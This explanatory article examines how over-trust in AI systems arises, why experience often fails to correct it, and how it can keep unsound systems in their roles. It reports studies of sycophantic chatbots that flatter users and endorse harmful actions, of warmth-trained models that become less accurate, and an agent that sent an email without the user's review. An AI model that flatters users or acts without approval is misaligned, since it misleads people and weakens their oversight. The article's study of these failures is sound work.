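# Over-trust in AI systems and how it entrenches them

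## What over-trust and entrenchment mean

Over-trust in an AI system is the belief that the system is more reliable, or better intentioned, than it is. Entrenchment can follow when people who hold that belief also decide the system's future. An entrenched system keeps or expands its role, even though it would lose that role if the people deciding had accurate beliefs about it. Engineers and psychologists studied over-trust long before chatbots, mostly in operators of autopilots and industrial machinery. Entrenchment concerns institutions, and economists already use the word for managers who make themselves hard to dismiss.

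The decisions involved are mostly routine. For example, a hospital renews its licence for a diagnostic tool, a software firm lets a coding agent merge changes without review, or a developer chooses which version of a chatbot to release. Each is an overseer, a person or body with the power to test, restrict, replace or promote an AI system. Overseers seldom observe a system's reliability directly, so they base their decisions on what they believe about it.

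### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A person's trust in a system is distinct from the system's trustworthiness. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a diagnosis. In Lee and See's account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the machine, and that intention leads to reliance only if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust a machine fully but not have time to switch it on.

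People also rely on AI systems they do not much trust. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons for reliance that have little to do with trust, such as saving time and reducing workload. Surveys also show use exceeding trust. In Melbourne Business School's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025), which covers more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% used AI with some regularity and 46% were willing to trust it. At work, 66% relied on AI output without evaluating its accuracy. Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025) shows the same gap among more than 49,000 developers. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% of them used or planned to use AI tools, 46% did not trust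 the tools' accuracy, and 3% trusted it highly.

Over-reliance means acting on a system's output, or leaving it unchecked, more than the system's real performance warrants. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Over-trust is one cause of over-reliance. Another is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking for oneself, which may affect even someone who would rate the machine quite accurately if asked. Ibrahim and colleagues at one point call over-reliance the behavioural consequence of excessive trust, which seems too narrow because they list other reasons for it themselves.

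The distinction between trust and reliance affects how to read experiments. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that researchers measure well-calibrated trust and appropriate reliance in largely the same way, for instance by counting how often users follow an AI prediction. A high count may reflect either belief or haste. Questionnaires do not resolve this ambiguity, because the trust people report can differ from the trust they show in their behaviour, as *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) notes.

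*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) argues that a person always trusts an AI model to keep some particular "contract", such as classifying correctly or treating different groups equally, and that researchers should state the contract. Whether that trust is justified also depends on context. A medical model may do well on samples that resemble its training data and badly on samples with rare features, so a doctor can be right about its average accuracy and still over-trust it on an unusual patient.

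### Competence and intentions

Someone who over-trusts an AI system may be wrong about what it can do or about whose interests it serves. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) call the first a matter of competence and the second a matter of alignment. An assistant is competent if it can do what users expect of it, and aligned if it acts according to their values and interests. Users can make the same mistakes about the company that built the assistant. They may think the company more skilled than it is, particularly at checking that its product is safe, or overlook that it earns money in ways that conflict with their interests.

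Manzini and colleagues give the example of an assistant that books holidays. The user sees it as something like a trusted friend, but its design makes it more likely to pick airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The assistant may be competent, so the flights leave on time, the hotel is clean, and the user may never discover that their trust was misplaced. Incompetence is easier to notice, at least when the user can recognise a wrong answer. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, can make users trust both the model's competence and its intentions too much, because they may mistake agreement for good judgement and flattery for goodwill.

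Some philosophers object that software has no intentions for anyone to be wrong about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that most philosophers treat trust as more than reliance. On one influential account, a trusted friend can betray us, but a broken alarm clock can only disappoint us. If trust requires a being with motives, trusting a machine is a category error. Manzini and colleagues reply that people experience their dealings with AI as trust even when they know it is a machine, and that AI systems are often too unpredictable for us to rely on them as we rely on a clock. The idea of over-trust does not depend on resolving this dispute, because a belief about a system's "intentions" can simply be a belief about which outcomes its behaviour tends to bring about, and for whose benefit. That belief is true or false whether or not the system has an inner life.

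### The running example

Suppose that AI systems come in two types. A sound system deserves its role, and an unsound one does not, whether through incompetence or bad aims. From the outside they look alike. Keeping a sound system yields 1 unit of value, keeping an unsound one costs 9, and removing either yields 0. If *p* is the chance that the system is sound, then

value of keeping it = *p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 9 = 10*p* − 9.

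Keeping the system is worthwhile only if *p*, the chance that it is sound, exceeds 0.9. If the true chance is 0.8 but the overseer believes it is 0.95, the expected value of keeping the system is −1.0, but the overseer thinks it is +0.5. Over a hundred such systems, the 80 sound ones gain 80 and the 20 unsound ones lose 180, for a net loss of 100.

The error does damage here because the truth and the belief lie on opposite sides of 0.9. An overseer who believes 0.99 when the truth is 0.93 over-trusts the system but still decides correctly. So does one who believes 0.85 when the truth is 0.5, a much larger error. The threshold also depends on the payoffs. If an unsound system caused a loss of only 1, the threshold would be 0.5, and both 0.8 and 0.95 would clear it. Over-trust is most likely to change a decision in roles where the loss from failure is much larger than the gain from success,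 because the threshold is high there and a system can easily fall below it while seeming to clear it.

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which new evidence should change the overseer's belief. She starts from a prior, the probability she gives to a claim before seeing the evidence, and expresses it as odds. She then works out how much more likely the evidence would be if the system were sound than if it were unsound, and multiplies the odds by that ratio. A belief of 0.95 is odds of 19 to 1, the true value of 0.8 is 4 to 1, and the threshold of 0.9 is 9 to 1.

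Suppose the system then makes a mistake that an unsound system is twice as likely to make as a sound one. The accurate odds that the system is sound fall from 4:1 to 2:1, a probability of about 0.67. The overseer's odds fall from 19:1 to 9.5:1, about 0.905, so she keeps the system. She has updated correctly on the evidence, and her only error is in her prior. After a second mistake of the same kind, independent of the first, her odds would fall to 4.75:1 and she would remove the system.

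When overseers' priors are wrong by accident, the errors could go either way and would partly cancel out across many people. A shared bias pushes errors in a predictable direction, so pooling many people's beliefs does not remove it.

### The counterfactual test

A system is entrenched if it would lose all or part of its role once the people who decide on that role knew the truth about it, or as much of the truth as a thorough and impartial investigator could establish. This test assumes that the costs, the alternatives and everyone's tastes stay the same.

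Jacovi and colleagues use a related test for trust itself. They call trust warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's real capability would change the trust. Trust based on a model's polished interface is unwarranted, because it would continue if the model's predictions got worse. The test for entrenchment instead varies beliefs about the system and looks for a change in the system's role.

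That role need not be official. Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is the actual power to determine what is decided. A diagnostic tool with no formal authority may have a great deal of real authority if doctors sign whatever it proposes. In that case, the test should include the doctors' beliefs as well as those of the hospital's management.

A hospital may know its system's faults but be unable to afford to replace it. If the cost of removal in the running example is 3, keeping the system at −1.0 is the smaller loss, and a hospital with entirely accurate beliefs would keep it. The system is then locked in by cost. The hospital's history may complicate this verdict. Ibrahim and colleagues describe how medical departments can restructure their work around AI and reduce human oversight. If over-trust led the hospital to let its specialists go, accurate beliefs would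 have kept the system out five years ago, even though they would not remove it today. Anyone who applies the test should therefore state which date they are applying it to.

A user who knows a system's faults and likes it anyway also falls outside the definition, since he would learn nothing new from the truth. There seem to be many such users. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn't Trust It* (2026) reports YouGov figures showing that 55% of American adults with at least one concern about using AI use it weekly, compared with 61% of those with no concerns. But these concerns are about AI in general, and a person can hold them and still overrate the assistant he talks to every day. A user's liking for a system may also depend on a belief, such as that its praise is sincere, and learning the truth might then change his mind. The same difficulty arises with GPT-4o, an OpenAI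 model that some users fought to keep.

Some over-trusted systems deserve their role. If the true chance is 0.93 and the overseer believes it is 0.99, correcting her belief would not change the system's role, so the system is not entrenched. Jacovi and colleagues allow for this, noting that people can place unwarranted trust in a trustworthy model without being let down. But if an update made the system worse, trust that never depended on its performance would not fall, and the system could become entrenched without anyone changing their mind.

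In a more awkward version, the true chance is again 0.8, but this particular system happens to be one of the 80 in a hundred that are sound. An all-knowing judge would keep it, but a judge with the best obtainable evidence would remove it. Philosophers similarly distinguish justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. The best-evidence standard is more useful for entrenchment, because no overseer is all-knowing and keeping every such system loses an average of 1.0 per system. This standard will sometimes apply the entrenchment label to a system that would have served well.

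Finally, a system may have done nothing to cause the mistaken belief. Manzini and colleagues mention marketing and technology journalism that exaggerate what AI can do. A system that benefits from such claims is still entrenched if it would lose its role once people learned the truth. The term is broader here than in economics, where the manager usually works to become irreplaceable. Inspecting only the system could miss this kind of entrenchment, because the people around it hold the mistaken belief.

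### Under-trust

People also make the mistake of trusting automated systems too little. Lee and See describe paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefits. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research on "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore accurate recommendations or avoid a system altogether. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust may be concentrated in groups such as older people and communities that earlier technologies left worse off, who would then miss out on useful services.

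Suppose the running example is reversed, so that the true chance is 0.95 and the overseer believes it is 0.8. She then removes a system worth +0.5. With these payoffs, wrongly removing a system forgoes at most 1 and wrongly keeping one can lose 9, but that asymmetry comes from the numbers chosen. For a tool that catches cancers doctors miss, removal could easily be the worse error. A wrongful removal may also be harder to discover, because an unused system produces no further evidence in its favour.

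### The argument from over-trust to entrenchment

The claim that over-trust entrenches AI systems rests on four premises:

1. Beliefs about AI systems often err in the systems' favour.
2. Experience often fails to correct those beliefs.
3. Authority follows belief: overseers give larger roles to systems that they think sound.
4. Screening and selection by biased judges favour systems that sustain the belief.

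The conclusion is that some AI systems stay in roles they would lose if people judged them accurately. Screening means using tests or terms of employment to tell sound systems from unsound ones, before or during use. Selection means that systems people keep, copy or retrain become more common than those they drop.

A favourable error that spans the threshold is enough to entrench a system for a while if the overseer acts on it, even if some of the argument's other premises hold only partly. The harm would be brief if experience corrected such errors quickly, but experience may not do so. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that repeated satisfactory use can raise people's reliance faster than the evidence warrants, while severe failures may be too rare to bring it back down. This argument is conceptual and concerns reliance, so it does not establish how often beliefs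 change in the same way. Over the longer run, screening and selection could make systems that attract over-trust more common.

Over-trust is a gap between belief and fact, and surveys of attitudes measure only the belief. Someone who expects a tool to be right 70% of the time sounds sceptical, but over-trusts it if the real figure is 50%. So beliefs may still err in AI's favour even though many people tell pollsters that they distrust AI. The same applies to Melbourne Business School's finding that people had become less trusting as adoption rose, compared with a study of 17 countries from before the release of ChatGPT.

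## Where mistaken beliefs about AI systems come from

The argument's first premise is that people often overrate AI systems. Researchers can test this by having people judge a system's output when its actual quality is already known.

### Teachers and the harsh grade

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with five answers, a list marking each answer as right or wrong, and a proposed grade of 5 out of 10. For about half the teachers, four answers were right, so 5 was too harsh and the fair grade was 8. For the rest, only one answer was right, so 5 was too lenient and the fair grade was 2. The researchers randomly assigned some teachers to be told that a colleague had set the proposed grade and others that an AI system had. Each teacher then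 gave their own grade, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair grade.

When the proposed grade was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.39 points from the fair grade if they thought a colleague had set it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. This difference of 0.20 points is about 14% of the gap under the human label. After adjustment for the teachers' backgrounds, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), or 22%. Keeping the proposed grade of 5 would have left a teacher 3 points off, so both groups removed about half of the error on average. When the proposed grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference. That estimate is imprecise (−0.63 to 0.41), although an analysis of harsh and lenient grades together found that the AI label mattered more for harsh ones.

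Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, the university's own account of the experiment, says the teachers were less likely to correct a harsh grade from an AI. The 22% refers to the size of the error that remained, not to the number of corrections teachers made. In the same account, Megalokonomou suggests that people interpret strictness as competence.

The evidence for her explanation is mixed. The teachers rated whoever had proposed the grade on ability, intent, fairness and other qualities. They rated the AI's ability below the human colleague's in both halves of the experiment, though the gap was smaller when the grade was harsh. Yet the paper's mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a third factor, attributes about 73% of the harsh-grade effect to the AI's *higher* perceived ability. These two results are hard to reconcile. The teachers also gave these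 ratings after they had graded, so some may have been justifying what they had just done.

The experiment is good evidence of over-reliance but weaker evidence of over-trust, because the teachers deferred more to a grader that they rated lower, and their willingness to let AI grade students averaged −1.0 on a scale from −5 to +5. The questions may have been too general to capture the teachers' beliefs. A teacher who thinks an AI is a poor grader overall could still expect it to be good at spotting flaws in a student's work, and so might over-trust its harsh grades and under-trust its lenient ones.

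The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. It was close to zero for older teachers and those in scientific subjects. Goulas and colleagues warn that the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap. If the pattern holds, the staff most likely to bring AI tools into a school may also be among the most likely to let a harsh grade stand.

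### Stated confidence

Many AI systems attach a confidence score to each answer. The scores are well calibrated if, for example, answers with a score of 70% are right 70% of the time. A user who cannot check the answers may have to rely mostly on the scores, and will then overrate any system whose scores are too high.

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with 126 people who had to identify the city in a photograph. They chose one of three cities, saw the AI's suggestion with its confidence score, and then made a final choice. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its confidence scores averaged 80% for one group of 42 people, 70% for another and 60% for the third.

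Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI (26%) recognised that it was overconfident, and most thought its confidence appropriate. Their trust in it did not differ significantly from that of the group with the well-calibrated AI, but they adopted its advice more often, 70% of the time compared with 57%. Their rate of "misuse", or following the AI when it is wrong, was 41% compared with 28%. The AI's help raised their accuracy by 7.2 percentage points, compared with 11.9 for the group with the well-calibrated AI.

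These participants had no feedback on whether the answers were right, so they had little chance of noticing the overconfidence. Feedback alone might not have helped much. Over 20 answers, an AI that is right 70% of the time will often score 60% or 80% by chance (the standard error is about 10 points), and that difference is as large as the overconfidence participants were supposed to detect.

People seem better at noticing individual errors. In an experiment from *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* (2026), about 200 people classified samples with help from an AI that made mistakes. Even without a warning about errors, 82% reported noticing some, compared with 93% of those who were warned. But people who followed the bad advice more often also found the AI more helpful and were more inclined to trust AI in health care (a correlation of 0.35).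 This is only a correlation, and the trust may have come before or after the errors.

Underconfident AI misled people just as badly in Li and colleagues' experiment. Only 12 of 42 people recognised the underconfidence. The 42 took the AI's advice 40% of the time, and their accuracy rose by just 6.5 points. So people's readiness to accept confidence scores produces over-trust only where the scores are too high. Li and colleagues cite research on language models that give wrong answers with great confidence, but they also describe systems that understate their confidence. A developer who wants people to adopt its product has more reason to fix underconfidence than overconfidence.

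In a second experiment, with another 126 people, the researchers told participants whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on every practice answer. This time 74% recognised the overconfidence, and the rest missed it despite being told. Misuse fell, but trust in the AI's accuracy also fell, to 4.4 on the researchers' scale, compared with 5.0 among people who had the same support and a well-calibrated AI. Both AIs were right 70% of the time. Participants seem to have taken the faulty confidence scores as a sign that the answers were faulty too, and they rejected so much good advice that their results did not improve.

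### Flattery

A model can also gain trust by agreeing with its user. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that, across 11,587 prompts, 11 models endorsed users' past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had decided that the poster was in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature.

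Those models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3. Newer models have since overtaken them, but sycophancy has not disappeared. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions. It agreed with users' stated views between 72% and 80% of the time on three sets of questions where 50% would be neutral.

Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments, with the analysis plan published in advance. In the first two, 804 and 801 people imagined themselves in a dispute where the Reddit forum had found them in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of live chat with a model set up either to affirm them or not.

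The researchers measured performance trust (belief in the adviser's capability) and moral trust (belief in its integrity), which match the distinction between competence and intentions. In the first and third experiments, people who received the flattering replies reported 6 to 8% more performance trust and 6 to 9% more moral trust than the others. They were also 13% more inclined to return to the model with similar questions. After the live chat, they were 25% more convinced that they had been in the right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship.

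In the imagined disputes, people put more trust in the reply that most outside judges would have called wrong. The same people often described the flattering models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The increases were modest, around half a point on a seven-point scale, but they followed a single conversation and all went in the same direction, which is consistent with a shared bias.

But these experiments compare approval with disapproval, so we cannot tell from them whether flattery raises trust or criticism lowers it. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. In the live chat, nobody knew who had been in the wrong in those disputes, so some of the people the model affirmed may have deserved it.

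Knowing that advice comes from an AI does little to stop it from swaying people. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had written the same text. People trusted the supposed AI less, by 0.56 points for performance and 1.09 for integrity, but the reply swayed their judgement of the dispute just as much. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result from an experiment with 1,601 Americans.

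People seem more willing to trust an AI's abilities than its motives. In the same experiment, flattery raised both kinds of trust by 0.68 points. If this effect and the discounts for being an AI simply add, a flattering AI would earn slightly more performance trust than a critical human, but about 0.4 points less moral trust.

### Warmth and apparent personality

Developers increasingly train chatbots to be friendly. This might affect users' beliefs about a chatbot's intentions more directly than flattery does, since people commonly take warmth as a sign that someone means them well. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent.

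Researchers had GPT-4o rewrite about 3,700 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then further trained five models, including GPT-4o itself, on the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the new versions came across as warmer. On questions about general knowledge, medicine, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, the warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, whose error rates ranged from 4% to 35% depending on the task. The paper's abstract gives a much larger increase of 10 to 30 points.

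The gap widened in situations where a user might most want a sympathetic listener, reaching 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad. When the user stated a false belief along with the question, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'.

To check whether any further training would have damaged the models, the researchers trained three of them on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model's knowledge score dropped. An overseer who looked only at such tests would therefore probably conclude that the warmer version was just as reliable.

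This is strong evidence that warmth can make a model less accurate, but Ibrahim and colleagues did not measure whether it made anyone trust the model more. If users' trust rises with warmth, or stays the same while accuracy falls, they will start to over-trust the model or over-trust it more. But for users who begin by trusting the model too little, a small fall in accuracy could bring their belief about its accuracy closer to the truth.

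Cheng and colleagues' first experiment gives little support to the idea that warmth causes over-trust. The researchers varied both the content and the style of the replies, making some warm and human-like and others neutral and machine-like. Style alone had no significant effect on either kind of trust, but flattery raised moral trust less when the reply was warm. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) cites earlier experiments with a similar result, in which people found a chatbot that was both very friendly and very agreeable inauthentic or manipulative. Warmth may work differently over months of companionship than in a single written reply, but for now the evidence that it causes over-trust is weaker than the evidence for flattery or stated confidence.

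### People who trust AI too little, or see through it

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people can also trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave professional radiologists AI predictions and found that the radiologists' performance did not improve on average, partly because they gave the predictions too little weight.

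They also mistakenly treated the AI's prediction and their own information as statistically independent. Suppose a radiologist's reading of a scan multiplies the odds of disease by 4, and the AI's prediction would do the same on its own. If the two were independent, she should multiply the odds by 16. If the AI's prediction is based on exactly the same shadow she saw, its agreement adds no information, and she should multiply them by only 4. A doctor who makes this mistake will be too confident when the AI agrees with her. This can happen even if she underrates the AI in general.

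The radiologists neglected an AI's advice while the teachers deferred to it, and part of the explanation may be how the two experiments were set up. Every grade that the Greek teachers saw was wrong, so any weight they gave it was too much. The radiologists' AI gave useful predictions, so a moderate weight could be too little. A person who gave every AI recommendation the same moderate weight would therefore look over-reliant in the teacher experiment and averse to algorithms in the radiologist experiment. The teacher experiment's comparison between labels is firmer evidence, since teachers corrected the same wrong grade less when it seemed to come from an AI.

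Some users also notice flattery and resent it. Noshin and colleagues collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT, all from the second half of 2025. Users complained about stock praise at the start of every answer and said they had lost trust in a system that reversed its position depending on how they phrased the question. Several had devised tests. One person planning a startup with ChatGPT gave it deliberately bad business ideas and found that it supported them all. Others put the same question to rival chatbots, or asked about their own work while pretending to be someone else.

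The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the posts can't be used to estimate what share of all users notice it. The tests also require something to compare the answer with, such as another source or one's own knowledge. The startup founder could recognise a bad idea because he had made it up, but someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness lacks that kind of knowledge.

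Many users who noticed the flattery kept using the chatbot but told it to take on a more critical persona or reworded their questions. Some wanted the affirmation, particularly people who were isolated or coping with trauma or poor mental health, and wanting it does not necessarily involve over-trust.

Naveed and Fain offer a different reason to doubt that flattery keeps winning trust. They compared GPT-5.4-mini's default behaviour with its behaviour when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic. In one test, a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer. The model finished with the right answer 82% of the time when told to put accuracy first, 60% by default, 45% when told to be mildly sycophantic and 9% when told to be strongly sycophantic.

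The researchers then had 200 people discuss policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one of the four versions. The sycophantic versions did not earn significantly more trust, respect or satisfaction than the default. With about 50 people per version, the study could have missed a small difference. Still, the result suggests that the benefit of flattery may level off, perhaps because the default model is already so agreeable.

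The same experiment also gives some of the clearest evidence for the first premise. People trusted the accuracy-first version less than the default, rating them 3.7 and 4.3 out of 5 on average. They trusted the strongly sycophantic version about as much as the default, even though it gave way to pressure far more often. However, they were discussing matters of opinion and had no opportunity to see this weakness. Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed the model's tone as well as its readiness to disagree, so people may have disliked how it disagreed more than the disagreement itself. In a second study, 198 people used the four versions for feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were equally good whichever version people used, so misplaced trust did no detectable harm there.

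People seem to trust an AI system more for some tasks than for others. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students did five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files and send emails. Their trust averaged between 3.8 and 3.95 out of 5 for finding a payment deadline, comparing internships, planning a schedule and checking which file to submit as coursework, but only 3.1 for writing and sending an email to a professor. Their wish for the agent to ask permission first averaged 4.65 out of 5 for the email and below 3 for every other task. All 20 objected that the agent had sent the email without showing it to them.

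Pochampally and colleagues call this trust calibrated because it varied with the task. They did not measure how reliable the agent was at each task, so we cannot tell whether the students' trust was accurate. The students also thought the email had gone less well than the other tasks, which could explain some of the drop in trust. Their wish for a check before the email went out makes sense regardless, because nobody can take back a sent email and the threshold for trust should be higher when failure would do more harm. It is encouraging that the students applied a higher threshold without prompting, although 20 computer science students are hardly typical users.

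### When beliefs err upward and when they err downward

*Human-Aligned AI Must Counter Overtrust* (2025) describes over-trust as the human baseline. That looks too strong as a general claim, since radiologists underweighted useful AI predictions and study participants rated identical advice lower because they thought an AI had written it.

People are most likely to overestimate an AI system when they cannot check its answers and instead judge it by something else, such as a confidence score or how much it agrees with them. They also overestimate it when its main weakness does not show in their conversations with it. A developer can influence all of these things without improving the system, and making it agree more with users may make it worse.

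People are more likely to underestimate an AI system when they have their own information to weigh against its output, when they compare it with a human adviser, or when they have just learned of a particular fault. They also seem more likely to underestimate it when it disagrees with them. This is unfortunate, because a system that is more accurate than its user will sometimes have to disagree.

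The same person can therefore make both mistakes. Suppose an overseer is deciding whether to keep each of two systems. One is accurate and blunt, with a 0.95 chance of being sound. The other is agreeable, with a 0.8 chance. She believes the blunt system's chance is 0.80 and the agreeable one's is 0.91. Her estimates average 0.855 and the true chances average 0.875, so on average she trusts the systems too little. But with a threshold of 0.9, she removes the blunt system, which was worth +0.5, and keeps the agreeable one, which is worth −1.0.

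The rest of the argument requires only this form of the first premise, in which people's errors favour the wrong systems. Naveed and Fain's participants made such an error when they trusted the most accurate version least. But ratings on a five-point scale do not translate into probabilities of soundness, so we cannot tell from these experiments how often such errors would put a real system over the threshold. Nearly all of the experiments also tested people in a single session, which gave them little chance to change their minds through experience.

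## Why experience often fails to correct them

People who work with an AI system for months see far more of its output than participants in a one-session experiment. If they found out every time it was wrong and updated by Bayes' rule, their estimate of its reliability would eventually come close to the truth, however much they trusted it at first, unless they had begun with complete certainty. Experience often fails to correct their trust because they learn the outcomes of only some cases, and those cases can give a misleading picture of the rest.

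### Twenty cases

Suppose a sound system errs in 1% of cases and an unsound one in 10%. As before, the overseer starts from a belief of 0.95 that her system is sound, or odds of 19 to 1. It is in fact unsound, and it makes 2 errors in its first 20 cases, the average number for an unsound system. An unsound system is ten times as likely as a sound one to make an error, so each error she finds multiplies her odds by 0.1. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.99/0.90, or 1.1. Her final belief depends on which cases she counts:

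| What she counts | Calculation | Odds | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 cases, checked: 18 correct, 2 errors | 19 × 1.1¹⁸ × 0.1² | 1.06 to 1 | 0.51 |
| 2 checked cases, both correct | 19 × 1.1² | 23 to 1 | 0.96 |
| 20 unexamined cases, all taken as successes | 19 × 1.1²⁰ | 128 to 1 | 0.99 |

The threshold for keeping the system is 0.9, so she removes it only if she checks everything.

If she picks two of the 20 cases at random, there is an 81% chance that both will be correct (18/20 × 17/19). She has reasoned properly from too little evidence, and more checking would correct her mistake. On average she will find an unsound system's first error on the tenth check, and any error in the first 17 checks takes her below 0.9. But if she checks two cases in every 20, ten checks take 100 cases, and in practice she also chooses whether to check at all.

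More data would not help an overseer who counts unexamined cases as successes. After 100 cases, her odds in the system's favor would exceed 260,000 to 1, whether or not the system was sound. She might make this mistake without noticing, for instance by treating an absence of complaints as proof that the system is working well. Colleagues can also cause it by fixing the system's errors before anyone records them, so it helps to keep separate records of raw and corrected performance.

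Many overseers probably notice some errors and count every other case as a success. Each apparent success then adds 0.095 to the log odds that the system is sound, and each noticed error subtracts 2.303, so the two balance when noticed errors make up about 4% of all cases (0.095 ÷ 2.398). An unsound system errs in 10% of cases, so an overseer who notices fewer than about 40% of its errors will on average become *more* confident in it with experience.

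### When trust decides which cases get checked

An overseer's trust can also determine which errors she sees. *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (De Véricourt and Gurkan, 2023) models a supervisor who works with a machine on a long series of decisions, such as a doctor deciding whether to perform biopsies. The doctor wants to know whether the machine is better or worse at the job than she is. She and the machine each assess the patient, and she decides. She learns whether the patient was ill, and so whether the machine was right, only if she performs the biopsy. Otherwise, her belief about the machine doesn't change. De Véricourt and Gurkan call this verification bias.

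In the first of two simpler versions of the model, the doctor relies only on her own judgement and compares the machine's assessment with the result whenever she performs a biopsy. She eventually learns the truth. In the second, she always follows the machine's recommendation and can become certain of the wrong answer in either direction.

For example, suppose a better machine would flag 90% of ill patients and 10% of healthy ones, and a worse machine 70% and 20%. Each correct alarm then multiplies the doctor's odds that she has the better machine by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and each false alarm halves them. If she uses the worse machine on 100 patients, half of them ill, she sees 35 correct alarms and 10 false ones, which together multiply her odds by about 6.5. She doesn't learn about the 15 ill patients the machine missed, because they never have a biopsy. If she had learned about them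 and about the 40 healthy patients it correctly passed over, her odds would instead have fallen by a factor of about 20,000.

When the illness is rare, false alarms make up more of what the doctor sees, and she can reject a good machine as a result. With these numbers, a doctor who always follows the machine's advice will conclude that the worse machine is better if more than about 44% of her patients are ill, and that the better machine is worse if fewer than about 23% are.

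In the main version of the model, the doctor weighs the machine's view against her own and gives it more weight as her trust grows. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine's judgement is better than hers, she never settles on believing it is worse, although she may waver forever. Whenever her trust falls low enough, she goes back to deciding on her own judgement, which gives the machine a fair test, and her trust recovers. But if the machine is worse and the illness is common enough, there is some chance that she becomes permanently convinced that it is better. Once she trusts it that much, its recommendations determine which patients have a biopsy, and she can discover its mistakes only in those patients.

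This asymmetry matters for entrenchment because only over-trust can become permanent in this model. Adding moderate mistrust to the model does not rule out either failure. The wavering may also explain some apparent algorithm aversion. ESMT Berlin's *Machines can make better decisions than humans, but how do we know*, the business school's own account of the research, points out that people who keep overriding a machine may be unable to learn how good it is.

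The result is a mathematical proof, so it shows that permanent over-trust is possible but not how often it happens. It also depends on the doctor overlooking how often the machine recommends no biopsy. In the invented example, the worse machine does so for 55 patients in 100, where the better one would do so for 50. If she knew these rates and used them, her odds would fall by a factor of about 30 instead of rising. Real hospitals also discover some missed illnesses later, when patients return with symptoms, though perhaps too late for anyone to connect them with the machine's advice.

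### Trust as reduced monitoring

The doctor in that model doesn't check because a biopsy is too serious to perform without a reason. Often people don't check because it takes effort, and saving effort is arguably much of the point of trusting anything. *Disentangling trust from cooperation* (Perret, Han and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as reduced monitoring of a partner's actions. Trust in this sense is a behaviour, whereas Lee and See treat it as an attitude. The behaviour still affects beliefs, since someone who checks less has less evidence to learn from.

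The model comes from evolutionary game theory, in which players copy the strategies of others who score better. Pairs of players meet repeatedly, and in each round each player either cooperates or takes advantage of the other. Checking what the partner did lowers a player's score. A player using the trusting strategy checks every round at first, then only occasionally once the partner's cooperative actions outnumber the exploitative ones by a set margin. If a check shows that the partner took advantage, the player permanently returns to checking every round.

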